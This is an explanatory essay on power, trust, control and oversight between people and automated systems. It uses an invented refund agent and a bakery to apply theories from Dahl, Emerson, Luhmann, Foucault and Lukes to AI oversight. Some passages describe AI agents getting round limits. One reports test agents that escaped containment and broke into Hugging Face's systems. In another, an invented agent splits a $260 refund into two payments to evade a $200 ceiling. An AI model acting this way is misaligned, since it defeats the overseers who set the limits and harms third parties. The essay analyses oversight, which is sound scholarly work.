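# Power, trust and control between people and automated systems, and their use in designing AI oversight

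## What do power, control, oversight and trust mean here?

Organisations leave a growing number of decisions to automated systems, such as software that prices insurance, moderates online posts, allocates welfare payments or writes other software. Usually a person, the overseer, watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong. Most discussion of this job concerns how much power the overseer keeps over the system, but the system also influences the overseer. An overseer who sees only what the system reports, and has little time to check it, will mostly act on it. Philosophers and political theorists have long studied relations between people in which one party limits another without fully directing them. The design of oversight draws on this work and on research by engineers and psychologists into what leads people to depend on machines.

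This section illustrates the terms with an invented online shop that receives 1,000 refund requests a day. A software agent handles all of them. The agent is an AI system that can take actions such as opening order records and sending payments. One employee oversees the agent, an outside company supplies it, and the results affect the shop's customers.

### Power to and power over

"Power to" is the ability to bring things about. With the agent, the shop has the power to settle 1,000 requests a day with one member of staff. "Power over" is a relation in which one party can change what another does. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024), a philosopher's account of power exercised through computing systems, gives the minimal case, in which Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he wouldn't otherwise do. She can do this by making his life better or worse, changing the options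 open to him, or changing what he believes and wants.

The refund agent can use all of these routes with a customer whose blender arrived broken. It can refuse her the money, offer only store credit, or tell her that the return period has expired, after which she may not bother to argue. The stakes for any one customer are small and confined to a single purchase, but Lazar also considers concentration, meaning how many people one party has power over, and the same agent answers every customer.

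For Lazar, whether power belongs to the system or to the people who installed it depends on effective control. If the designers or the shop can effectively control what the system does, they hold the power and the system is their tool. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale beyond their control, the system itself may hold power. On his account, it doesn't have to be conscious or a moral agent to do so.

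The distinction between "power to" and "power over" is worth keeping for oversight. A more capable agent can increase what the shop can do while reducing what the employee can change, and using a single word for both would hide that. Not everyone accepts the distinction. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that power to is also a matter of social relations, so the two are aspects of a single concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* describes deep disagreement over the basic definition of power.

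When one party has power over another, the controlled party is the person or system whose actions the other restricts or steers. Its room for action is the set of options those restrictions leave it. If the employee forbids the agent to pay out more than $200, the agent can still pay any amount up to $200, refuse to pay, or ask the customer for a photograph. Theories of power differ on why the controlled party so often keeps some room for action.

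### Control and oversight

Lawmakers and companies often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate them by timing, purpose and level in the organisation. Control means acting on a system or person, before or during operation, to keep behaviour within chosen limits and prevent failures. It is part of day-to-day operations. Oversight means observing and reviewing a system's behaviour, with the authority to have it corrected or stopped. On their account, it happens after the fact or at the level of management and policy, to detect failures, repair them and give people reasons to avoid future ones.

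The $200 ceiling is a form of control. The employee would be exercising oversight by reading a sample of last week's refusals and reopening the ones that look wrong.

Control and oversight have different prerequisites. Control needs either limits that somebody can state in advance or a person who can judge on the spot. A ceiling on payments is easy to state as a limit, but "treat unusual cases fairly" is not. Oversight needs the ability to detect failures. Manheim and Homewood point out that a second review can catch what a tired reviewer missed, but further review doesn't help if the reviewers don't understand enough to recognise that kind of error. Oversight after the fact also works best where someone can undo the damage, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent transfer in time. The shop can pay a wrongly refused customer a week late, but it may still lose her business.

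The boundary between control and oversight is less clear than the definitions suggest. Oversight needs control to prevent harm. An employee who spots a payment to a fraudster a minute before it leaves can prevent the loss only if they can block the payment. Manheim and Homewood also show that the label depends on what one counts as part of the system. In their example, a human inspector rejects faulty products from an automated production line. If the system is the line alone, the inspector oversees it from outside and remedies its errors. If the system includes the inspector, the same inspection is a control within it. Manheim and Homewood leave this choice to management and want it documented, because it can affect how people run the system. In the refund case, a practical way to tell control from oversight is to check whether the employee acts before or after the money moves.

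### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is willingness to depend on another party under risk. It is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the party one depends on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a trustworthy person is at least competent and willing to do what others trust them to do. Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. The employee may trust an agent that makes frequent mistakes, or distrust one that makes almost none. Trust is also usually specific to a task. She might trust the agent with late parcels but not with suspected fraud. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability on the task.

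Relying on a system means acting on its output or leaving a task to it, whatever one's attitude toward it. Most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, people rely on an alarm clock and may feel disappointed when it breaks, but it hasn't betrayed them. People still disagree about whether a refund agent is more like the clock or more like a colleague, and whether trust in it is really trust in the company behind it.

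Trust and reliance do not always go together in a workplace. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, observe that people may follow the outputs of a system they distrust because procedure leaves them no alternative, and may decline advice on a particular task from a system they think trustworthy. A shop that counts how often the employee accepts the agent's decisions is therefore measuring her reliance, and would need other evidence to learn whether she trusts the agent.

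Several accounts of trust add that the truster refrains from checking. Someone can reduce the risk of depending on another person by monitoring and constraining them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that past a certain threshold, more monitoring means less trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* treats it as an open question whether a person who monitors past such a threshold trusts at all. The checking rate is the share of a system's actions that an overseer examines. If the employee opens 50 of the day's 1,000 cases, her checking rate is 5%. She might check so few because she trusts the system or because she is short of time.

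### Three ways to involve a person

The employee can approve each action before it happens, which people in the field call having a human in the loop. The agent drafts a decision, and the customer hears nothing until the employee approves it. This is in principle the strictest arrangement, but 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day leave her just under 29 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is merely to approve a predetermined decision provides only "a veneer of human oversight". They think approval can work as control, provided somebody designs for it and can show that the person has the time and understanding to exercise judgement.

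Alternatively, the agent can act on its own while the employee watches its decisions on her screen and intervenes if needed. This is called having a human on the loop. She doesn't have to click to approve each decision, but this works only if she notices problems in time. Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection controls, run too fast for anyone to do that. In slower systems, a person who gets too many alerts may start ignoring them.

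Or she can set goals and review results. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* describes agent products that now work this way. A person states an outcome and sets what the agent may and may not do, the software sends an alert when it needs approval, and a running log records each step. The label for this arrangement is less settled. Manheim and Homewood list a "human-after-the-loop". The European Commission's ethics guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Kramer Levin in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, list "human-in-command" alongside the other two, which is probably the nearest equivalent.

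One system can mix all of these. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes dividing the work by risk. The AI decides routine, low-risk matters alone, makes proposals under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and leaves high-risk decisions to a person. The shop might leave late parcels to the agent and send every accusation of fraud to the employee. Someone still has to define low risk, and a shop that measures risk only in money will treat a $15 refund as low-risk even when the customer badly needs the $15.

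People also change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers users of Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing software. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, but the data come from one company's product. Because the product required manual approval by default, some of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect users getting round to changing the setting. The users who reach 750 sessions are also only those who liked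 the tool enough to keep using it.

### Who can restrict whom

The parties to the refund example stand in several relations at once.

| Who restricts whom | Relation | Means | Room for action left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee → agent | Control and oversight | Payment ceiling, required approvals, review, pausing the agent | Any decision within the limits |
| Agent → employee | Power over, through outputs | Which cases it flags, what it recommends, how it summarises a file | Opening any case, overruling the agent, pausing it |
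| Agent → customer | Power over | Paying, refusing, offering credit, demanding evidence | Sending more evidence, complaining, asking for a person |
| Customer → agent | Weak power over | What the customer discloses, an appeal to the employee | Nearly everything |
| Employee → customer | Power over | The shop's final answer on an appeal | Taking the dispute outside the shop |
| Supplier → agent | Control | Training, built-in rules, updates | Whatever the built-in rules permit |
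| Supplier → employee | Power over, through design | Which settings and records the product offers | Any use of those settings, reporting faults |
| Employee → supplier | Weak power over, through the shop | Fault reports, advice on renewing the contract | How it builds the product |

The supplier and the customers never deal with each other directly, but the supplier affects every customer because it shapes the agent that answers them. The customers can restrict the supplier only through the shop.

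The agent's power over the employee is the least obvious entry, since she has the authority to pause it. To illustrate how such power can arise, Yasseri and colleagues describe an AI system that recommends how to allocate work in two offices. In one, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify overriding them. The same software has more influence in the second office. The shop could unintentionally produce the same effect if the employee could accept a refusal with one click but had to write an explanation to overturn it.

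The employee's limits narrow what the agent does but don't fully determine it, and the agent's outputs constrain the employee's actions in the same way.

### Why this is a practical matter in 2026

Agents now carry out tasks with too many steps for anyone to approve one by one, so suppliers have begun to change their products. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that approving each action would no longer be the default on most Claude Code plans. An October update extended the change to most Claude apps. An automated check now reviews the agent's actions, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to proceed.

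Anthropic backed the decision with a test, which the software developer Willison (2026) described on his weblog. Partway through a session, each of 1,053 paid testers received a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automated check would have blocked 89%. Willison accepts that constant requests for approval wear people down, but he notes that the remaining 11% would still have gone through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's wider claims about security. Those reservations are fair, since Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, the human testers' result is a problem for any company that treats an employee's click as control.

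## Why does power limit what others do without deciding it?

A bakery owner who wants one of her bakers to work on Saturdays can ask him, offer him more money or threaten to dismiss him. Whichever she tries, he still has to come in and do the work, so he has some room to refuse, bargain or do the job badly. Four accounts of power, first published between 1957 and 1982, explain this room to act differently and disagree about whether power always leaves any.

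### Power as a change in probability

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Dahl contrasts two people giving orders to drivers. A man on a street corner commands everyone to keep to the right, and they all do, but they would have done so anyway. A policeman orders drivers to turn at a junction where most traffic goes straight, and they turn. Only the policeman has power over the drivers. Dahl concludes that A has power over B to the extent that A can change what B does. This is nearly the same definition as in Lazar's case of Alice and Bob, except that it makes power a matter of degree.

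Dahl turned this idea into a measure, which he called M:

M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

Suppose the baker works on a Saturday with probability 0.9 when the owner asks him and 0.2 when she doesn't, because he sometimes comes in to finish an order. Then M = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Over ten Saturdays, she can expect him to work on nine if she asks each time and on two if she never asks, so asking adds seven. She can still expect him to stay at home on one Saturday when she asked him to work.

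M ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when A's action makes no difference. In Dahl's example, a student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a polite request from his teacher doesn't change that. If the teacher threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. One person's power over another can therefore vary greatly with the means used. M is negative if a son goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn. The father doesn't intend this effect, but M doesn't depend on intentions.

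The formula allows M to equal 1, which means B always does x when A acts and never does it otherwise. So in Dahl's account B may have no room for action, and each case has to be checked. M alone doesn't show how much room B has. The baker's 0.7 could also come from 1.0 − 0.3, in which case he never refuses a request, or from 0.7 − 0, in which case he refuses three in ten. Whether the owner's request settles the matter depends on the first probability, not the difference.

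M also doesn't measure how the owner gets her way. Dahl thought a full description of a power relation needs four things: its base (the resources A can draw on, such as the right to dismiss), the means (the threat to use them), the scope (the things B does in response) and the amount. M covers only the amount. Two bakers can have the same score even if one comes in because he likes the owner and the other because he is afraid of her.

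Comparing two power holders is harder still. Dahl could get each of ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, almost without fail. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary unless one was ready to treat the two relations as comparable, because no valid method combines the scope, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale.

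Even within a single institution, the data can mislead. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on the Senate, using votes from 1946 to 1954. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote and joined it would rank at the top without having influenced anybody. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. To solve it, researchers would need records of what each senator did before the vote, and these hardly exist. The order of events matters for the same reason. A company president looks powerful if employees instantly obey his every new policy, but not if the head of sales proposed each policy to him first.

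M is least accurate for power that nobody visibly exercises. Suppose the baker begins to fear for his job and comes in most Saturdays without being asked. The second probability rises to, say, 0.85, and M falls to 0.05, although the owner's power over him has grown. Guzzini (2001), a scholar of international relations, discusses this mistake in *Another sociology for IR?*, a study of power. He uses the philosopher Peter Morriss's term for it, the "exercise fallacy", which means finding power only where one person visibly breaks another's will. A defender of Dahl could reveal the missing power by comparing this bakery with one whose owner has no right to dismiss anyone. That stretches the definition a little, since the right to dismiss belongs to the base and is not an action, and it requires a second bakery that is alike in every other respect.

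### Power as the other side of dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, avoids the exercise fallacy by defining power as a potential. A's power over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. Emerson, a sociologist, objected to calling a person "powerful" without saying over whom, because the same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another. For him, power belongs to the relation, and its source is the other party's dependence. He wrote this as a pair of equations:

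- power of A over B = dependence of B on A
- power of B over A = dependence of A on B

B's dependence on A rises with B's "motivational investment", meaning how much B wants what A can help or hinder B in getting. It falls as those things become more available elsewhere, allowing for what B must give up to get them there. Emerson specified only these directions and left how the two variables combine as a question for research.

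If the baker has rent to pay and this is the only bakery in town, he depends heavily on the owner. If a second bakery opens across the street, her power over him shrinks, even though she has done nothing and her legal rights haven't changed. Emerson uses this dependence to explain why power limits what people do without deciding it. The owner can push the baker only as far as he needs her, so a demand will fail if meeting it would be worse for him than losing the job.

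The owner depends on the baker too, perhaps because the baker is the only one who can manage the old oven. Emerson insisted that two parties still have power over each other when they are equally dependent. If we score each party's dependence out of ten, neither has an advantage whether both score 8 or both score 2, but each can get a great deal out of the other at 8 and little at 2. Emerson therefore distinguished the power advantage, which is the difference between the two powers, from the cohesion of the relation, which is the average of the two dependences.

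He argued that an unequal relation is unstable because the stronger party tends to use its advantage. This creates tension, which sets off changes that reduce the inequality. Since each party's dependence has two components, exactly four changes can restore the balance.

| Change | How it works | In the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The weaker party comes to want less of what the stronger one provides | The baker cuts his spending and cares less about keeping the job |
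| New relations | The weaker party finds other sources | The baker takes shifts at a café |
| Giving status | The stronger party comes to want more of what the weaker one provides | The bakers treat the owner as the best in the trade, and she grows attached to their good opinion |
| Coalition | The stronger party loses its other sources | All the bakers agree that nobody will work Saturdays except on shared terms |

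Emerson used an example of children at play to show how outsiders affect the power between two people. Two children who are each other's only playmates will probably take turns choosing the game. If a third child moves into the street and befriends one of them, the child with two friends needs the first friend less and gradually starts getting his way, perhaps without either of them understanding why. If the two who depend on him become friends with each other, the balance returns. Similarly, in another of Emerson's examples, home builders are weak as long as they can borrow from only one lender, so they welcome any new one.

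Weaker parties can gain power by giving status to a stronger one, though this is the least obvious way to do so because it seems to reward the stronger party. In Emerson's invented figures for a five-member group, the group depends on its most valued member at a level of 5, while she depends on the group at a level of only 1 and could easily leave. If the members honour her until their regard matters to her at a level of 5, they gain power over her. The least valued member depends on the group at 5, while it depends on him at 1. He can restore balance by caring less, until his own dependence is also 1.

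Coalitions also explain the limits of authority, which extends only as far as other people are willing to support it. In Emerson's example, a university dean can make a lecturer hand in his grades on time because the rest of the faculty back the demand. If the dean tried to make the lecturer polish his car, the same colleagues would take the lecturer's side.

Emerson's theory doesn't predict which of the four changes will happen. He said this depends on the circumstances, so a critic can object that almost any outcome fits the theory. The theory also risks being circular, because someone who measures the baker's dependence by how often he obeys will always find that power equals dependence. Measuring wants and alternatives separately from obedience avoids this problem. Emerson briefly reports two experiments in which people conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less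 if other groups accepted them. These results support the two components of dependence but don't test the four balancing changes as a set.

### Power through an alternative both sides want to avoid

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann asked why anyone would take another person's decision as the starting point for their own. The person who receives a command may have no interest in the specific thing it requires. *Power (Macht)*, an entry in the handbook *Unlocking Luhmann*, describes acceptance as improbable in such cases. On Luhmann's account, power is a medium of communication that makes acceptance probable. The owner has power when the baker takes her choice of Saturday as the premise for acting, so she doesn't possess it in the way she possesses a van.

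The owner and the baker must both have been able to choose otherwise. She could have picked another day or closed at weekends, and he could have said no. If he couldn't have refused, his turning up wouldn't be evidence that her command had any effect.

Power works through a sanction that neither party wants. The owner makes dismissal the consequence of disobeying her instruction. If she dismissed the baker, she would lose a trained worker and face several weeks of disruption, and he would lose his income. He has more to fear, so he comes in, and the dismissal never happens. According to the entry, power exists in the difference between obeying and this avoided alternative.

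The owner's power therefore fails as soon as the baker would rather lose the job. She must then back down or dismiss him, and either way he doesn't work on Saturdays. *Power (Macht)* applies the same reasoning to Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. The United Nations set an ultimatum, but Iraq did not withdraw. The United Nations would have had power over Iraq only if Iraq had obeyed, and its use of force showed that it lacked that power.

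In this account, a reward involves power only when someone threatens to withdraw it, as with a bonus the baker has come to count on. An offer of extra pay is not power. According to Guzzini, Luhmann excludes such offers because counting them would leave nothing to separate power from money, or even from love, which also lead people to accept what others choose.

In politics, the alternative that people avoid is ultimately physical force. Christian Morgner and Michael King explain in their introduction to the 2017 English edition of Luhmann's *Trust and Power* that without power, somebody would constantly have to threaten immediate violence. Political power shifts the violence to other times. The political order begins with force, and force remains a future event that people can avoid by obeying the law, so a tax office can work by sending letters.

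Using force often increases power, but this is compatible with Luhmann's account. If the owner dismisses one baker, the other five may start turning up on Saturdays. Her power over the dismissed baker has ended, but the others still want to avoid dismissal and now find the threat more believable. The handbook entry similarly argues that violence matters to power through its effect on people's acceptance of later commands.

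A second, more serious objection concerns Luhmann's treatment of physical force as the ultimate sanction. Guzzini doubts that force is always what people fear most. Nuclear weapons, for example, are of little use for influencing interest rates. He argues that Soviet governments preferred to keep their Cold War rivalry with the West military because they expected to do worse in an economic contest. If he is right, the basic mechanism still holds, but the avoided alternative differs from one relation to another, and an observer has to identify it in each case.

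### Power over people who can act

In *The Subject and Power* (1982), the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault defines power as action upon the actions of others. Violence acts directly on bodies or things, forcing them, breaking them or closing off every possibility. Power needs someone who continues to act and has a range of possible responses. Foucault wrote, "Power is exercised only over free subjects, and only insofar as they are free." He added that slavery is not a power relation when the man is in chains, because that is physical constraint. A baker who could walk out, but whose rent is due on Monday, is subject to power.

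"Free" here means that a person faces several possible ways of behaving, even if others have influenced them. *‘Critique will be the art of voluntary inservitude’*, a chapter on Foucault and the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie, adds that for Foucault freedom is neither a property nor a stable state, and that nobody can claim to be finally free. So we can't treat the baker's freedom as a fixed amount from which the owner takes a share.

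Foucault used "govern" broadly, to mean structuring the field of people's possible actions. The owner does this, often in ordinary ways, through the rota, the rates of pay and the rule about who holds the keys. She can make an action easier or harder, or forbid it absolutely, and the baker can still act in other ways. Foucault distinguished power from consent, which may be a condition or a result of power but is not what power consists of. He also distinguished it from capacities over things, such as kneading dough, and from communication, such as telling someone the opening hours. In practice these overlap. When the owner trains a new baker, she exercises power, works with dough and communicates at the same time.

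Inequality comes from what Foucault called differentiations, such as differences in legal position, wealth, status, language or know-how. These differences make power possible and also result from it. For example, a business owner sees the accounts and talks to the suppliers because she runs the business, and what she learns makes it harder for anyone else to run it.

Foucault held that every power relation leaves some means of escape, because the other party goes on acting. Each side sets a limit to the other, and the relation may be reversed at that limit. If the owner tightens her control to make a stubborn baker submit, she pushes him toward either complete helplessness, where she is handling an object, or open opposition, where she has to react to what he does. Between those extremes, stable arrangements can direct people's conduct for a long time and with reasonable certainty. Foucault's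 position doesn't imply that people have much room to act.

Foucault's example of the chains separates physical constraint from power too sharply. A chained man can't leave, but he may still be able to decide whether to answer a question, and his captor can exercise power over that decision through threats or promises. It seems better to apply Foucault's test to each action separately, so that the captor physically constrains the man's movements and has power over what he says.

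Another complaint is that Foucault finds power everywhere. He thought a society without power relations could only be an abstraction, and Guzzini warns that a cause which is always present explains very little. Foucault would answer that he never offered power as a general explanation, and that he wanted to know how people exercise it in a given case, what means they use, what purposes they have and which differences between them they rely on. That answer is reasonable, but it means that someone who finds a power relation in the bakery still has to answer those questions about it.

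### Where the accounts differ

| Account | Must the weaker party be free? | Where the asymmetry comes from | Can power run both ways? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl | No, M can reach 1 | Resources and the means of using them, which M doesn't record | Yes, with a separate M for each direction |
| Emerson | Not stated, though the weaker party must be able to resist | Unequal dependence | Yes, in every relation of mutual dependence |
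| Luhmann | Yes, and so must the stronger party | One side fears the sanction more | Only one way within a single command, though both sides fear the sanction |
| Foucault | Yes | Differences in law, wealth, status or knowledge | Yes, and the relation can reverse |

The case of a guard who wants a protester to leave a building illustrates the disagreement about freedom. If he threatens to arrest her and she walks out, he exercises power under all four accounts. If he carries her out, he exercises none according to Foucault and Luhmann, because she has done nothing that he could have influenced. Emerson's theory barely applies either, because the guard isn't using anything she wants from him. Dahl's measure, M, depends on how the observer describes the response. M is close to 1 if the response is "she ends up outside", but not if it is "she walks out", because lifting her doesn't make her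 walking out more probable.

Luhmann and Foucault's conclusion that power leaves room for action is therefore partly a matter of definition, because they call the cases without room something else, such as force or constraint. Their definitions don't show how common those cases are. The distinction may not matter to the woman on the pavement, but it has practical consequences for the guard. A guard who carries her out has to do all the work, and do it again if she comes back, while a guard who persuades her to walk relies on her to do the walking. People who use power get others to act for them, and those others may act differently than intended. This seems the best general explanation of why power limits what others do without deciding it. Emerson's two variables are the most useful guide to how much room remains in a given case.

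Power can run both ways in Luhmann's account too, although its basic distinction is between superior and inferior. The owner also wants to avoid the dismissal, so a baker who realises this can refuse to work one Saturday and leave her to decide whether it is worth losing him. This resembles the owner's dependence on the baker in Emerson's second equation.

### When power shapes what people want

In the bakery example so far, the baker would rather have his Saturdays free. Suppose instead that the owner spends a year telling her young bakers that only lazy people take weekends off, and by the end they volunteer to work Saturdays. She no longer has to ask or threaten them, and she has no resistance to overcome.

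In 1974, the political theorist Steven Lukes made cases like this famous as the third dimension of power. In the first dimension, one side wins an open dispute. In the second, it keeps the issue off the agenda so that no dispute takes place. In the third, it shapes what people want, so they never form the wish that would have led to a dispute. Lukes objects that a theory that looks for conflict, or for someone's will being overcome, will miss the most effective kind of power.

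The objection has force against Dahl's empirical work on votes. His formula can meet it better than many critics assume, because it doesn't mention what B wants. It requires only that A's action come before B's response and that the two be connected, with no limit on the delay. One can count the year of talks as the action and compare these bakers with others who never heard the talks, though such a group is hard to find. If 90% of the bakers who heard the talks would work a given Saturday, and 20% of the others would, M is again 0.7.

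Emerson described a version of the problem. A young woman with a strict upbringing badly wants to go out on dates, and a young man who occasionally takes her out presses her for sex. She can revise her moral views and be less troubled by his demand, or she can give up on dating. Emerson called the first response cost reduction. It makes complying less painful but leaves the young man's power unchanged, so she is just as exposed to his next demand. Only the second response reduces her dependence. This distinction is probably the most useful reply to Lukes, because an observer can check what alternatives a person has even when that person reports being content. The reply is incomplete, though, because if the owner made the bakers want the job more in the first place, Emerson's theory accounts for their higher dependence but not for who produced it.

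According to Guzzini, Luhmann's early work accepts that power can exist where a will never forms. But the mechanism Luhmann describes needs an alternative that both sides see and want to avoid, and the contented bakers see no sanction to avoid.

Foucault goes further than Lukes. He studied how power makes individuals into subjects, in the double sense of being subject to someone else and tied to an identity of their own. On this view, other influences would have shaped the bakers' wants even without the owner's talks, so there were no pure wants for the talks to distort. Foucault can describe in detail what the owner did, but he has no obvious standard for calling the bakers' new wishes false.

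Lukes needs such a standard, and this is the main difficulty for his position. To an observer, bakers whom the owner has misled look the same as bakers who happen to like Saturdays. To tell them apart, somebody has to say what is in the bakers' interest, and that person may substitute their own preferences for the bakers'. One modest test is whether the bakers keep the wish after they learn how they came to have it and get a real chance to choose differently. This test will not settle every case, because people can endorse a preference because they have lived with it for so long.

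### Who answers for the use of power

Saying that someone has power is often a first step towards holding them responsible. The political theorist William Connolly, whom Guzzini quotes, thought that attributing power to a person is "more like accusing him of something" than describing his role. If the owner could have closed on Saturdays, the bakers can ask her why she didn't.

Guzzini argues that Luhmann's later theory makes this question hard to ask. In that theory, society consists of systems of communication, such as politics, law, the economy and science, each of which works by its own distinctions. Luhmann tied power to politics and denied that politics ranks above the other systems. Guzzini thinks either decision alone would have left power important. Together they reduce it to one function among many, and because systems, not people, act, nobody can be held responsible for the result.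 Existing divisions, such as the one between politics and the economy, then look like technical necessities. Guzzini compares this to Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative. In the bakery, the owner's hold over her staff would become a matter of economics and so not open to political challenge.

Morgner and King defend Luhmann, calling it a fundamental misreading to see him as anti-humanist or as ignoring people. In their account, he accepted that social systems can't exist without people, but claimed that the meaning of a communication depends on the communications that follow it, and that no individual can set it at will. This answers the accusation that he forgot about people, but not Guzzini's complaint about responsibility, because a theory can have a place for people and still give no way of deciding which of them should explain themselves.

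A better defence is that Luhmann never meant to allocate blame. Morgner and King report that he wanted to keep moral concepts out of sociology until it had a theory of its own, and thought it might be worthwhile to engage with moral views of the world after that. This plan is coherent, but anyone who has to assign responsibility needs a second theory. Guzzini suggests looking to Foucault, who questions how independent people are but still treats the person as the place where power relations meet.

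The charge also applies much less to Luhmann's earlier work. In his 1975 book on power, he argued that power can arise wherever people communicate, because they can always take into account that they might harm one another. *Power (Macht)* allows that even on the later theory, power can occur outside politics, though it can't sustain itself there in the same way. Guzzini prefers the version Luhmann held before he confined power to a single system. On that version, the threat of dismissal is an exercise of power, and the owner may have to justify it.

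## Can an automated system be the controlled party?

The bakery owner could threaten her baker because he had rent to pay. The shop's refund agent has no rent, savings or other job to go to. When the employee caps its payments at $200, she changes what it does, but it isn't obvious that she has the kind of power over it that the owner has over the baker. She may only have adjusted a machine, like someone turning down a thermostat.

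Most accounts of power support that reading. Luhmann and Foucault require that the controlled party could have acted otherwise, and Emerson requires that the weaker party want something. Even Dahl, whose formula mentions neither freedom nor wants, wrote about relations among people.

Suppose the shop owes a customer $260 for a broken food mixer. The ceiling on single payments blocks the transfer, so the agent sends her two payments of $130, though nobody told it to split the sum. One could say that the agent is just an instrument and that people made a mistake. One could also call it a party to the relation, because its instructions left its conduct open. Or one could call it a party in a functional sense, because it behaves like one, without making any claim about freedom or will.

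### The agent as an instrument

If the agent is an instrument, power relations exist only among the people involved: the shop, its supplier, the employee and the customers. Hipólito and Podosky (2025) defend a version of this view in *Beyond control*. They sort views of AI by whether people can control it and whether it is neutral or value-laden. Instrumentalists regard AI as controllable and neutral, determinists as uncontrollable and neutral, and substantialists as uncontrollable and value-laden. Hipólito and Podosky prefer what they call critical theory, which regards AI as controllable and value-laden. On their view, when AI seems out of control, somebody is usually controlling it for purposes the public may not share.

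In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) reasons similarly about a July 2026 incident. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each step, but OpenAI had told the agents to pursue advanced attacks, had made them less likely to refuse such work and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben concludes that saying a model "went rogue" misplaces accountability.

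He seems right about who should answer for the attack. But OpenAI's staff could not have listed those 17,600 actions beforehand, and Hugging Face's defenders could not have predicted what would come next from knowing the staff's choices. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. It can stop the split payment by rewriting its rule to cover the total paid to each customer, but it still won't know what the agent will do when the new rule blocks it. By Lazar's test of effective control, the agent isn't entirely the shop's tool.

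### Conduct that instructions leave open

Systems differ in how much of their behaviour is fixed in advance. Bächle, in *The age of machine autonomy?*, describes automatic systems as reacting to a simple threshold. In the shop, such a system might refund every claim under $20. Automated systems follow detailed rules that people wrote in advance, while autonomous systems find patterns in unfamiliar data and adapt to cases nobody planned for. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, take a similar distinction from engineering, where autonomy means reaching goals under uncertainty without human intervention. The shop bought its agent because it is autonomous in this modest sense and can understand a rambling email about a food mixer. Kropp and Renner also cite Lucy Suchman's warning that agents become less reliable as they become more capable of pursuing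 their own interests.

Philosophers often object that a machine isn't autonomous because it has no free will. Bächle replies that autonomy is a relation rather than an essence. Autonomy means both self-sufficiency and freedom from outside control, and nobody has either completely, since people rely on language, laws and their own bodies to act for themselves.

Kropp and Renner add that people sometimes act automatically too. Their example is Noah, a boy who learned to wash his hands during the pandemic and later developed a compulsion to do it. A wristband measures his skin conductance and heart rate and gives him a gentle signal when his stress rises, so that he can use what he learned in therapy. Noah's behaviour is partly automatic, and the device helps him regain some choice. They call this joint production of action "co-agency". Noah is a composite drawn from research projects, so his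 case illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. It also shows only that people can be less free than we assume, and gives no reason to think the wristband could have acted otherwise.

Open conduct isn't enough to make something a controlled party. A die's landing is unpredictable, but nobody has power over the die. The refund agent differs because its conduct responds to the restriction. When the ceiling blocks one way of settling a claim, the agent finds another. Water also runs around a dam, but the employee can restrict the agent with a sentence, which wouldn't work on water.

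If an overseer sets the payment software to reject anything over $200, no single payment can exceed that amount, whatever the agent does. This is close to a guard carrying a protester out of a building. If she instead writes "do not pay more than $200" in the agent's instructions, the result depends on how the agent processes that sentence along with everything else in the case, including a customer's plea for an exception. The written instruction is more like a command, because the agent may depart from it. The same overseer can therefore constrain a system in one respect and steer it in another.

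Kropp and Renner also conclude that forward-looking responsibility can't belong to separate actors, human or digital, because it arises within the network that connects them. They distinguish it from accountability, which falls on whoever must answer for the consequences. Their conclusion about responsibility is of little use to a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused, since she needs someone to complain to, but they could still agree that the shop is accountable and that she should write to it.

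### A party in a functional sense

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls anything that can set goals an "entity", whether a person, a company or a machine. People say that a corporation wants higher profits without believing it is conscious, and the paper proposes speaking of an AI system in the same way if it shows enough goal-directed behaviour. It treats simpler AI systems only as means by which other entities reach their goals, and more autonomous agents as both means and entities.

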